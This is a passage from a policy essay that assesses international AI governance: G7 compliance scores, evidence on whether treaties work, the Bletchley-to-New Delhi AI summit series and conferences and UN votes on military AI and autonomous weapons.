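These percentages are easy to misread. If every member had started work and none had finished, the score would be 50 per cent. The G7 has eight members for this purpose, including the European Union, so a score of 75 per cent could mean that four had complied fully and four had started but not finished, or that six had complied fully and two had done nothing.

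The method has biases in both directions. When researchers find no evidence that a member acted, they score it −1, which may punish a government for poor record-keeping. But they prefer commitments that allow progress within a year and leave public evidence, and these may be easier to keep. They also don't require proof that the summit caused the action, so a government can get full marks for a law it would have passed anyway. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether promises match later policy than of whether summits change policy.

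### High marks for modest promises

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that members' compliance with AI commitments has averaged 92 per cent since 2018, compared with 78 per cent for all subjects since the summits began. He concludes that governments carry out what their leaders jointly promise, but the AI average is based on four commitments.

| Summit | Host | AI commitments | Commitments in the average | Compliance |
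|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Canada | 24 | 1 | 75% |
| 2019 | France | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2020 | United States | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2021 | United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| 2022 | Germany | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2023 | Japan | 6 | 1 | 100% |
| 2024 | Italy | 25 | 0 | – |
| 2025 | Canada | 48, plus 22 on quantum technology | 0 | – |

A fifth commitment with a score of 50 per cent would have lowered the average to 84. The wording of the commitments matters even more. In 2019 the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and every member complied. In 2021 they said they would aim to rally partners around their approach to AI, and the score of 94 per cent means at most one member fell short. A 2018 promise to promote retraining for workers, which required governments to do something specific, scored lowest. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about shallow promises.

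The scores for digital policy as a whole are lower. In *G7 France*, a volume published for the 2026 summit, Scott counts 271 commitments on digital technology and related subjects since 2016. According to the volume, the research group has scored 22 such commitments, with an average of 74 per cent. That average is hard to reconcile with the yearly scores in the same volume, which include 97 per cent for 2023 and 94 per cent for 2024 and never fall below 72 per cent. By December 2025, six commitments from that year's summit in Kananaskis, Canada, had reached 83 per cent.

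None of this shows that hosts keep their promises better than guests. Rapson and Kirton (2024) include the host country in a model that predicts compliance, but including it does not establish that hosting matters. The United Kingdom has the highest digital score, at 90 per cent, followed by the European Union at 88 and Canada at 86. The European Union has no turn in the G7's rotating presidency, so a member can evidently score well without one. A fair test would compare each member's score for the summits it hosted with its own score for the others. Even that test could be biased towards hosts, because the Global Governance Program lets researchers consider, as a last criterion, which commitments the host's experts and ministries find significant.

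### How much of the agenda the host sets

The number of commitments is better evidence of a host's influence than the compliance scores. AI commitments rose from none in 2017 to 24 at Canada's summit in 2018, then fell to one when France hosted the next year. AI did not become less important in those 12 months, so the host is a plausible explanation. Canada's summits of 2018 and 2025 account for about three quarters of the commitments on AI and quantum technology that Kirton counts, though growing public interest in AI probably explains some of the later increase. Canada's priorities also changed between the two summits. Of the AI commitments in 2018, 88 per cent dealt with risks, compared with 17 per cent in the leaders' AI statement of 2025.

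Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports that digital subjects made up 47 per cent of commitments at Kananaskis and that their share fell at the Évian summit in June 2026. He calls the 47 per cent the peak of steady growth since 2009, but Kirton's figures do not support this. They show no digital commitments in 2012, 2014 or 2015, and a share below 9 per cent in every year from 2016 to 2024 for which Kirton gives totals. The share then jumped from 7 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2025.

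That jump came partly from a fall in the total number of commitments, from 465 in 2024 to 149 in 2025. If Kananaskis had produced 465 commitments, the same 70 on digital subjects would have been 15 per cent of them. Bitter attributes the fall at Évian largely to the high number of commitments overall and to the attention that wars and economic problems took up. He gives no percentage for Évian and thinks its digital commitments had more substance. The leaders agreed, for example, to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models. The lower share therefore does not show that France had less control over its summit than Canada did, or that the G7 had lost interest in AI.

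### Whether treaties change behaviour

G7 commitments are political promises, and a convener might hope that a treaty would do more. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a review that they and their colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2022. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases, found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

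Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no measurable benefit, and some results pointed towards harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments joined for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

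Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was the only feature drafters can choose that was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is a bad sign for AI agreements that rely on reporting, but inspections can still be useful because members can't punish cheating they can't see.

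Poirier told Nautilus that treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries appeared to have more impact than those negotiated by hundreds. The team attributes this to large groups weakening a text until everyone can accept it. Poirier also suggested that small groups may already be like-minded, in which case their treaties would look effective even if they changed little.

For conveners, the most relevant finding is that effects were largest when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change how governments behave. If so, a conference has value before any legal duty begins. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case signing did not cause the change. The choice of starting date can also hide an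 effect, because a study that counts from entry into force will miss any policy change a government made when it signed and may wrongly conclude that the treaty did nothing.

The same doubt applies to enforcement. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, so the penalties could reflect commitment as much as cause it. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, which appears to be the study's protocol, lists comparisons by enforcement and by the number of countries involved. This makes it less likely that the researchers picked out these patterns after seeing the results. However, the protocol's examples of enforcement include "naming and shaming", whereas the published finding concerns sanctions and similar consequences.

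It is also too strong to say that treaties "do not work". Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some may lack an observed effect because nobody has studied them rigorously. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted each estimated effect into a z-statistic, which normally divides the effect by its margin of uncertainty. This shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, so a small effect in a huge sample can get a higher value than a large effect in a small one.

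A review also inherits the faults of the studies it combines. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, had warned about such faults before the review appeared. Human rights scores and treaty membership both tend to change slowly, so they can move together by coincidence, and researchers may then credit a treaty with an improvement it did not cause. If that mistake is common, the true record of human rights treaties is worse than the published studies suggest.

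The review supports giving an AI treaty a small membership and real penalties, such as the loss of a members-only benefit, more than it supports pessimism about treaties in general.

### What 327 policy documents can show

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied forums where the United States and China do not simply set the terms. Their team at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy collected 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, 85 from the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies. The researchers used a language model to sort the texts by theme, then checked the quotations by hand and mapped how the themes were connected.

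All four forums shared ten priorities, including jobs, education, climate policy and gender equality, but pursued them differently. To reduce bias in AI systems, for instance, APEC favours supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union wants training data that represents African cultures. The researchers conclude that forums can work together without adopting identical laws. They also argue that power over AI governance lies in "convening the conversation rather than monopolising the technology".

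The documents support the conclusion about shared priorities much better than the one about power, because they show what governments were willing to write down together, not what they did or who persuaded whom. Governments can also agree on broad themes while committing to very little. Kirton counted only five commitments on AI among the 195 made at the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, and described most of the five as unambitious.

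Turobov and colleagues point to a better way to test their claim. The G20 presidency rotates, and non-Western countries held it for most of the period from 2016 to 2024. Researchers could record what each government wanted before its presidency, then check whether the G20's texts on AI moved towards that position during its year in charge and stayed there after the next government took over.

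## The AI summit series, host by host

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park also change hosts each time, but governments volunteer rather than taking turns in a fixed order. So far each host has picked its own theme and most of its guests, so researchers can't treat the series like a rotating presidency. It is better to study the four summits as separate cases, looking at what each host wanted and what it got.

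### Britain at Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain had five objectives for the AI Safety Summit. It wanted governments to share an understanding of the risks of frontier AI, agree on a way to cooperate, identify safety measures for companies, find topics for joint research, and see examples of beneficial uses. Ministers reported on these a week after the summit in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023).

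Britain invited China, without which an agreed view of the risks would have been much less useful. China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also lists Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

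The governments that endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that cybersecurity and biotechnology were special concerns. Despite this warning, they promised only to identify shared risks, develop their own policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. A government could do all of this without requiring anything of its AI developers, which probably made the declaration easier for the United States and China to endorse.

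Most of what lasted came from Britain's work around the declaration. It commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, which became a series. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Britain also launched the first government AI safety institute, and companies at the summit promised to let it test models before release. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had already published safety policies with British encouragement.

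Ministers told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". A host's assessment of its own event is weak evidence, but others later supported part of the claim. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that Britain and the United States had the strongest technical expertise on the major AI security problems. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) credit a "Bletchley effect" with leading Singapore, the European Union and the United States to set up their institutes.

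The American institute is a doubtful example, because Washington announced it in the same month as the summit and may have planned it anyway. Britain didn't need a summit to found its own institute, because it already had a government taskforce on frontier AI. The summit more plausibly helped Britain get access to unreleased models, which only the companies could grant.

### South Korea and Britain in Seoul, May 2024

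South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, a smaller event that Britain had announced as a "mini virtual Summit". Ten countries, including the hosts, and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration. (Singh and colleagues' total of nine countries leaves out South Korea, although they name it among the endorsers.) China, India and Brazil had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not endorse this one. The signatories called for more safety institutes and a network to connect them.

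The more important result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises made by sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, South Korea's Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu AI. Zhipu joined even though the Chinese government did not endorse the summit's declaration.

IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from a think tank on AI policy, summarises what the companies promised:

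1. They would assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, from development to use.
2. They would define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable.
3. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The third promise is unusually strong for a summit document, since it could require a company to abandon a product. But each company defined its own thresholds, and lenient ones could make the promise easy to keep. The companies were also supposed to present their safety frameworks at the next summit, in Paris.

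By early 2026, several companies had not published the frameworks they had promised, according to IAPS, which does not name them. It also found that companies varied in how open they were and how much they let outsiders evaluate their models. Nobody was responsible for enforcing the promises, and the host of the next summit had other priorities.

Velasco and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the commitments from the early summits. Companies' voluntary promises can therefore have a lasting effect if a regulator adopts them, though the drafters of the code might have reached similar rules without the Seoul summit.

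South Korea's own gain is the hardest of the four to identify because it shared the chair with Britain. The agenda became broader, but either host may have wanted that change. The declaration's title called for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", and Velasco and colleagues cite Seoul as a precedent for discussing the opportunities of advanced AI as well as its risks.

### France in Paris, February 2025

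France wanted the summit to attract investment as well as discuss risk. It added tracks on the future of work, innovation and culture, and AI in the public interest. According to CSIS, the wider agenda made consensus much harder but helped France draw interest to its AI sector. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe. Companies often save announcements for a big occasion, so these totals don't show how much money the summit attracted.

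About 60 governments and regional bodies, including China, endorsed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. CSIS counts 61 countries and blocs, while a table by Singh and colleagues lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

A government spokesperson said Britain refused to sign because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough to address the harder questions about national security.

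The American reasons are less clear. Vice President JD Vance warned against regulation in his speech and said he had not come to talk about AI safety. According to RUSI, *The Times* reported during the summit that Washington had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. Many observers also suspected that the Americans objected to the language on diversity and inclusion. France kept at least some of the disputed topics, since the text that EU governments received three days before the summit was already titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025).

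If these accounts are right, France could not have won both countries back by making the text stronger or weaker throughout. Britain wanted more on governance and security, while the United States wanted less on the environment and the United Nations. The take-it-or-leave-it model cannot represent this disagreement because it puts every text on a single scale of strictness. France might have found a text on narrow security risks that both could accept, but it would not have suited France's wider agenda or its investment drive.

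Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks France sidelined safety as well as widening the agenda. Organisations used hotels around Paris to present the companies' safety frameworks and research on security threats, because the official programme had no room for them. Discussion of Bengio's report took place in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the safety researchers who had hoped for a second Bletchley, so he was likely to be disappointed, but his details are specific enough to take seriously.

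France's approach harmed it mainly through bad publicity. CSIS observed that the two refusals dominated the news coverage. France still had partners, and by November 2026 it was able to call another meeting and issue the Paris Call.

### The safety institutes change their names

After the Paris summit, the British and American AI safety institutes and the international network of such institutes all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the summit. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

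The early institutes focused on managing the risks of AI and coordinating safety measurements between countries, and their concerns included bias and freedom of speech. According to Singh and colleagues, the institutes now test models for threats to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also help set technical standards and seek voluntary commitments from companies.

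This narrower purpose may have helped the institutes survive. After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the United States would more easily accept cooperation on the security of the most advanced models, because it requires less regulation of the wider economy. The American body began under President Biden and continued under President Trump, who had little sympathy for Biden's approach to AI. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026) described the network as still active in March 2026.

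Britain kept the part of the Bletchley process that it could run itself, but had less success keeping frontier risk on the agenda once other hosts were setting it.

### India in New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series, and more than 20 heads of state or government attended. It wanted to move the discussion from how companies build frontier models to how poorer countries can use them. Seven working groups covered subjects such as skills, science, energy and access to computing resources. India also presented itself as a "third way" between the leading AI powers.

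The number of endorsers depends on when they were counted. Press reports in the first days gave 86 and 88. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran, which suggests that the text demanded little.

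The declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk", and does not mention frontier AI. It uses "voluntary" ten times. The governments only "take note" of most of the initiatives in the text, rather than adopting them. One of these is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to AI resources.

Some of this looks like concessions made to win endorsements. India's working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing models, which became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. Inclusivity was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, but the word is absent from the declaration. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, attributes such changes to outside pressure without identifying the governments that applied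 it. The changes fit the objections that observers attributed to Washington in Paris, but this evidence is circumstantial.

However, some omissions from the text were not concessions, because India had not wanted those subjects included. It had moved away from frontier risks in its own preparations, and Singh and colleagues note that it did not push for "safety" in the declaration.

India also settled the wording early. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the draft that EU governments received on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. It is almost word for word the final text and already has the new name for the commons. When the declaration did not appear on the expected day, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that there was already "huge consensus" and more than 70 signatories, and that he hoped to pass 80, according to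 Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The delay probably had more to do with collecting signatures than with negotiating the text.

The American delegation endorsed the text, although its leader, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher in Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), saying the American endorsement showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. The two readings are compatible, since a voluntary text suits companies that want to avoid regulation.

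Thirteen developers also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. Both are useful, but unlike the Seoul commitments, neither would ever require a company to withhold a model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, still thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

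India's clearest gain was attention from investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Vaishnaw said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Two Indian groups made the largest pledges, Reliance with $110 billion over seven years and Adani with $100 billion by 2035. Both might well have invested at home without a summit. India had also just introduced a long tax holiday for cloud companies that use data centres in the country, which is at least as good an explanation for foreign interest as the summit.

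The diplomatic gains were more mixed. India signed a bilateral declaration on AI with the United States and joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, after friction over its purchases of Russian oil. These steps improved relations with a pivotal state, but they fit poorly with the idea of a third way. China sent a small delegation, which may reflect rivalry with India, but the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year, so the delegation's size is weak evidence of a snub.

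The United States used the event well. It announced a new programme to bring partner countries' companies into American AI exports, and a volunteer corps to help them deploy the technology. Kratsios redefined "sovereign AI" as owning and using the best technology available, preferably American, whereas many delegates understood it as independence from foreign suppliers. Hosting gave India a platform and control over the draft, but India could not stop a more powerful guest from using the event to promote its own agenda.

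### Switzerland in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair it and host the following one in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*.

When the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit, he said he wanted it to focus on international law and commonly accepted rules. He also urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance (BOOM, *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). The official plans from August are more cautious. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, 2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", puts equal weight on prosperity and on "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", and does not mention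 international law. The Swiss have appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, to help shape the summit and recruit senior participants.

The word "safe" is at least back in the host's description of its summit, but that is still far from a text that both the United States and China would endorse.

### Whether a secretariat would help

In January 2025, before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues were fairly optimistic about the series. They credited it with the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments and Bengio's report, and thought its ability to meet regularly without a formal structure had been a strength. They also warned that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in advanced AI, and that the agenda could drift. The team was not neutral, because Bengio was a member and organisers of earlier summits attended its workshop.

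They proposed dividing the series into two tracks. The first would cover the governance of advanced AI and include mainly countries with leading developers, along with the developers themselves. The second would cover the benefits of AI and include many more countries. A committee of the core countries would set the agenda of the first track, and the host would control the agenda of the second. A small permanent staff would work with people appointed by each host, and the previous, current and next hosts would coordinate their plans. Technical meetings between summits would check progress on earlier promises.

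The series grew much larger over the next 18 months but did not adopt this structure. In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues blamed host-driven agendas and the makeshift secretariat for the series' limited effect on policy, and again argued for two tracks and a more permanent staff. The Emirates' role as co-chair in Geneva is a small step towards the coordination they wanted.

What happened to the Seoul commitments supports their diagnosis. Companies made promises under one pair of hosts, but the promises fell due under another pair that had little interest in checking them. A permanent staff could have collected the promised frameworks and published a list of the companies that had not delivered them.

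But a secretariat could not have made governments want new commitments. The proposed core group would include the United States, which has opposed global governance of AI since 2025. It could keep the agenda narrow if the core countries all had to agree, or stop attending if a majority could overrule it. Permanent staff would probably have done more to preserve the promises made in 2023 and 2024 than to win stronger ones from governments in 2025 and 2026.

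Alanoca and Okolo put more weight on what hosts want. They see a clear shift in Paris and New Delhi from safety and governance towards innovation and promoting national AI champions. Companies got prominent places in New Delhi, while civil society groups were largely limited to side events. A host pays for the summit and has to justify the cost to its voters, who can appreciate a new data centre more easily than a paragraph on model testing. This incentive would remain even if the series had a permanent staff, unless other countries shared the cost or controlled part of the agenda.

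### The case for broad participation

Singh and colleagues argue that the New Delhi summit made the wider use of AI and its benefits for development legitimate aims of international cooperation, rather than secondary matters to take up after safety. India got by far the broadest endorsement in the series, from all the G7 countries as well as China and Russia. For Singh, this showed that a developing country could set the terms of a major discussion about technology and have others accept them. Most countries will use AI systems that others built, so they have good reason to care about languages, skills and affordable access, and would gain little from a series devoted only to frontier models.

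Broad participation can also keep a forum available for when governments are more willing to act. Adding a subject to a meeting that 90 countries already attend is easier than persuading them all to attend a new one.

But even on India's chosen subjects, support fell when the text became more specific. Ninety-two governments and organisations endorsed a declaration that took note of the charter on access to AI, while 25 endorsed the charter itself, which was also voluntary. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, adds that the summit created no means of enforcing its principles. The broad endorsement of the declaration shows that India was an acceptable host, but it is weaker evidence that other governments will help deliver what India wanted.

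Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, raised a more basic doubt in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). He said that so few countries develop frontier systems that nothing forces their governments to consult the rest. On this view, the 90 signatures have little effect on what the laboratories do. The criticism is fair for a summit on frontier risk, but much less so for a summit on farming, schools and hospitals, where each government decides for itself how to use AI.

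### What changed between the summits

The table sets the endorsements beside the number of references to AI safety in each text, as Singh and colleagues counted them.

| Summit | Endorsers | References to AI safety | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Yes | No | Yes |
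| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Counting words is a crude way to measure content, since a text can mention safety often and require nothing. Still, the trend after Seoul is clear. The lists of signatories grew longer as the references to safety disappeared, and the hosts may have been giving up content to get more signatures.

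The lists of endorsers make this less certain. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley text in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text. Those 26 had already accepted a warning about catastrophic harm, so most of them had no fixed objection to such language. The other 64 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text were not among the original Bletchley endorsers, but Britain had kept its summit small, so nobody knows how many of them would have endorsed the earlier text if asked.

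Changes of government are another possible explanation. The United States endorsed two texts under Biden and refused the third a few weeks after Trump took office. The third text also had a different host and a much wider agenda, and any of these changes could have caused the refusal.

Paris and New Delhi make a better comparison, because the same American administration refused the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi one. The second text had weaker language on inclusion and the environment and made nearly everything explicitly voluntary, which suggests that the wording mattered. But relations between the United States and India were also improving, and the Americans had agreements to sign in New Delhi. It would have been awkward to celebrate a partnership with India and reject its declaration in the same week.

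Britain's behaviour is harder to explain by the wording. It refused the Paris text on the grounds that it contained too little about global governance and national security, then endorsed a New Delhi text that contains even less about either. Its stated objection is therefore unlikely to be its only reason. Britain may have preferred not to split from the United States on either occasion, though its government has not said so.

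Between 2023 and 2026, AI models also became far more capable and attracted far more investment, so governments had more reason to fear missing out. The agenda might have shifted towards investment even if Britain had hosted every summit.

The Geneva summit will allow one more comparison, probably with the same American administration in office. Switzerland could ask the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text to endorse Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm as well. The number that refused would show how much of India's support had depended on leaving that warning out.

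## Conferences on military AI

The summits that began at Bletchley Park have mostly left military uses of AI to other meetings. Since 2023 governments have discussed them in a series of conferences where each state decides whether to endorse the text, under a weapons treaty whose parties decide by consensus, and in the UN General Assembly, which votes. Many of the same states take part in all three, so comparing the results gives some idea of how much the decision rule affects them.

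### The REAIM meetings

The Netherlands called the first conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. It did not invite Russia. About 80 governments sent delegations, and around 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. The modest text asked states to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law, and invited them to write national policies on the subject.

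South Korea hosted the second meeting in Seoul in September 2024. More than 90 countries came, and about 60 endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which included support for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China sent a delegation and did not. But two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have preferred to settle that question directly with the United States, or it may have disliked something else in the blueprint.

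Spain hosted the third meeting in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. At the first count, only 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed its 20 principles, and the United States and China had not, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, testing and training. They also encourage states to share information about their oversight of such weapons, but only "where consistent with national security".

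More states endorsed the text later. The host's list, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names. Some reposted lists omit South Korea, a founder of the series, but the Spanish list includes it, and RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*, citing Reuters, named it among the first signatories.

| Meeting | Attendance | Endorsers | United States | China |
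|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 80 governments | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 90 countries | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 countries | 35 at first, 45 later | No | No |

The explanations for the low number of signatories in A Coruña come from other people at the summit, not from American or Chinese officials. Several told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Both explanations may be right, and the number of signatories is not evidence for one over the other.

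Spain's list of endorsers includes 22 of the European Union's 27 members. The five missing are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, and the first four have also left the landmine treaty. Governments that feel threatened by Russia and rely on American protection had reasons to avoid both limits on new weapons and annoying Washington, which may explain why these five did not endorse the principles. But Finland, which has a long border with Russia and also left the landmine treaty, did endorse them, as did Ukraine.

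The AI summit in New Delhi opened less than two weeks after the A Coruña conference, and both the United States and China endorsed its declaration. They had not endorsed the A Coruña text, although neither document was binding. The New Delhi declaration was about spreading the benefits of AI and committed its signatories to very little, whereas the A Coruña text described how armed forces should behave.

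The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. If he is right, a declaration can't solve the problem, since each government would still do better by ignoring it. Even governments willing to hold back if their rivals did would need good information about one another's weapons, and the phrase about national security lets them withhold it.

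The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) describes Spain, with the Netherlands and South Korea, as the centre of the world's biggest debate on the subject. The Dutch and South Korean gains are easier to check. The two governments took the subject to the UN General Assembly, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records both speaking for a resolution on military AI. The Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5 and called further talks in Geneva. The conferences probably helped build that support, though a resolution that mainly arranges a discussion is easy to support.

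### An American declaration at a Dutch conference

The United States used the meeting in The Hague to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, presented it on the day the conference issued its call to action. Because the Dutch had gathered the governments and the press, the United States could reach both with a text it had written alone.

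The declaration listed practices such as legal reviews of new weapons, oversight by senior officials, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this restated existing Pentagon policy, so it put few new limits on American forces. Washington then dropped a provision on human control over nuclear weapons from the second version, published in November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of about 30 supporting states in London on 1 November, the opening day of the Bletchley summit, so the United States promoted the declaration around two conferences that other states had called. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia were not among them.

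It is hard to say that the American launch harmed the Netherlands. Many states supported both texts, and the launch brought the Dutch conference more attention. But the Dutch could not stop a powerful guest from promoting its own project at their event, and neither could India in New Delhi three years later.

The declaration depended heavily on the continued interest of the United States, which wrote it. States have no formal procedure for leaving a political declaration, so an administration can drop one without announcing it. The evidence that this happened under President Trump is mostly indirect. The United States did not join the A Coruña text, and it voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that the resolution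 risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

That reasoning doesn't strictly rule out the declaration, which left every decision to national governments. But a government that sees even an exchange of views in Geneva as a step towards central control is unlikely to put much effort into recruiting signatories for international norms. Other states that endorsed the declaration can keep following its practices, but they have lost the sponsor that gave it weight.

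### A weapons treaty with a consensus rule

"Autonomous weapon" usually means a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The main talks about such weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Earlier deadlocks there led Canada to start separate talks on landmines and Norway to do the same on cluster munitions. The convention has five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and supporters of new rules want a sixth on autonomous weapons.

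The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol, a mandate to negotiate one, or even the agenda of a meeting. A state doesn't need this veto to avoid new duties, because a protocol binds only the states that consent to it. Russia, for example, could let the others negotiate one and then stay out. A state that blocks the negotiation presumably expects the treaty to hurt it even if it doesn't join, for instance by making its weapons harder to sell or its conduct easier to condemn.

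Austria wanted a forum without a veto, and in 2023 it led the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, as Computer Weekly reported. In April 2024 it hosted a conference in Vienna that more than 140 countries attended. The Assembly includes all 193 UN members and can request reports and start talks by majority vote, but it can't make binding rules on weapons. The second resolution, in 2024, set up consultations in New York that included every state for the first time, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty.

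Austria did not try to replace the CCW, however. The 2025 resolution asked the convention's members to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), lists 21 sponsors, from Belgium and Switzerland to Cuba and Venezuela. Such a varied group is good evidence that taking up the subject did not isolate Austria, although none of the leading military powers was among the sponsors.

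### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members, votes on each text a few weeks before the full Assembly does. The figures in the table are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

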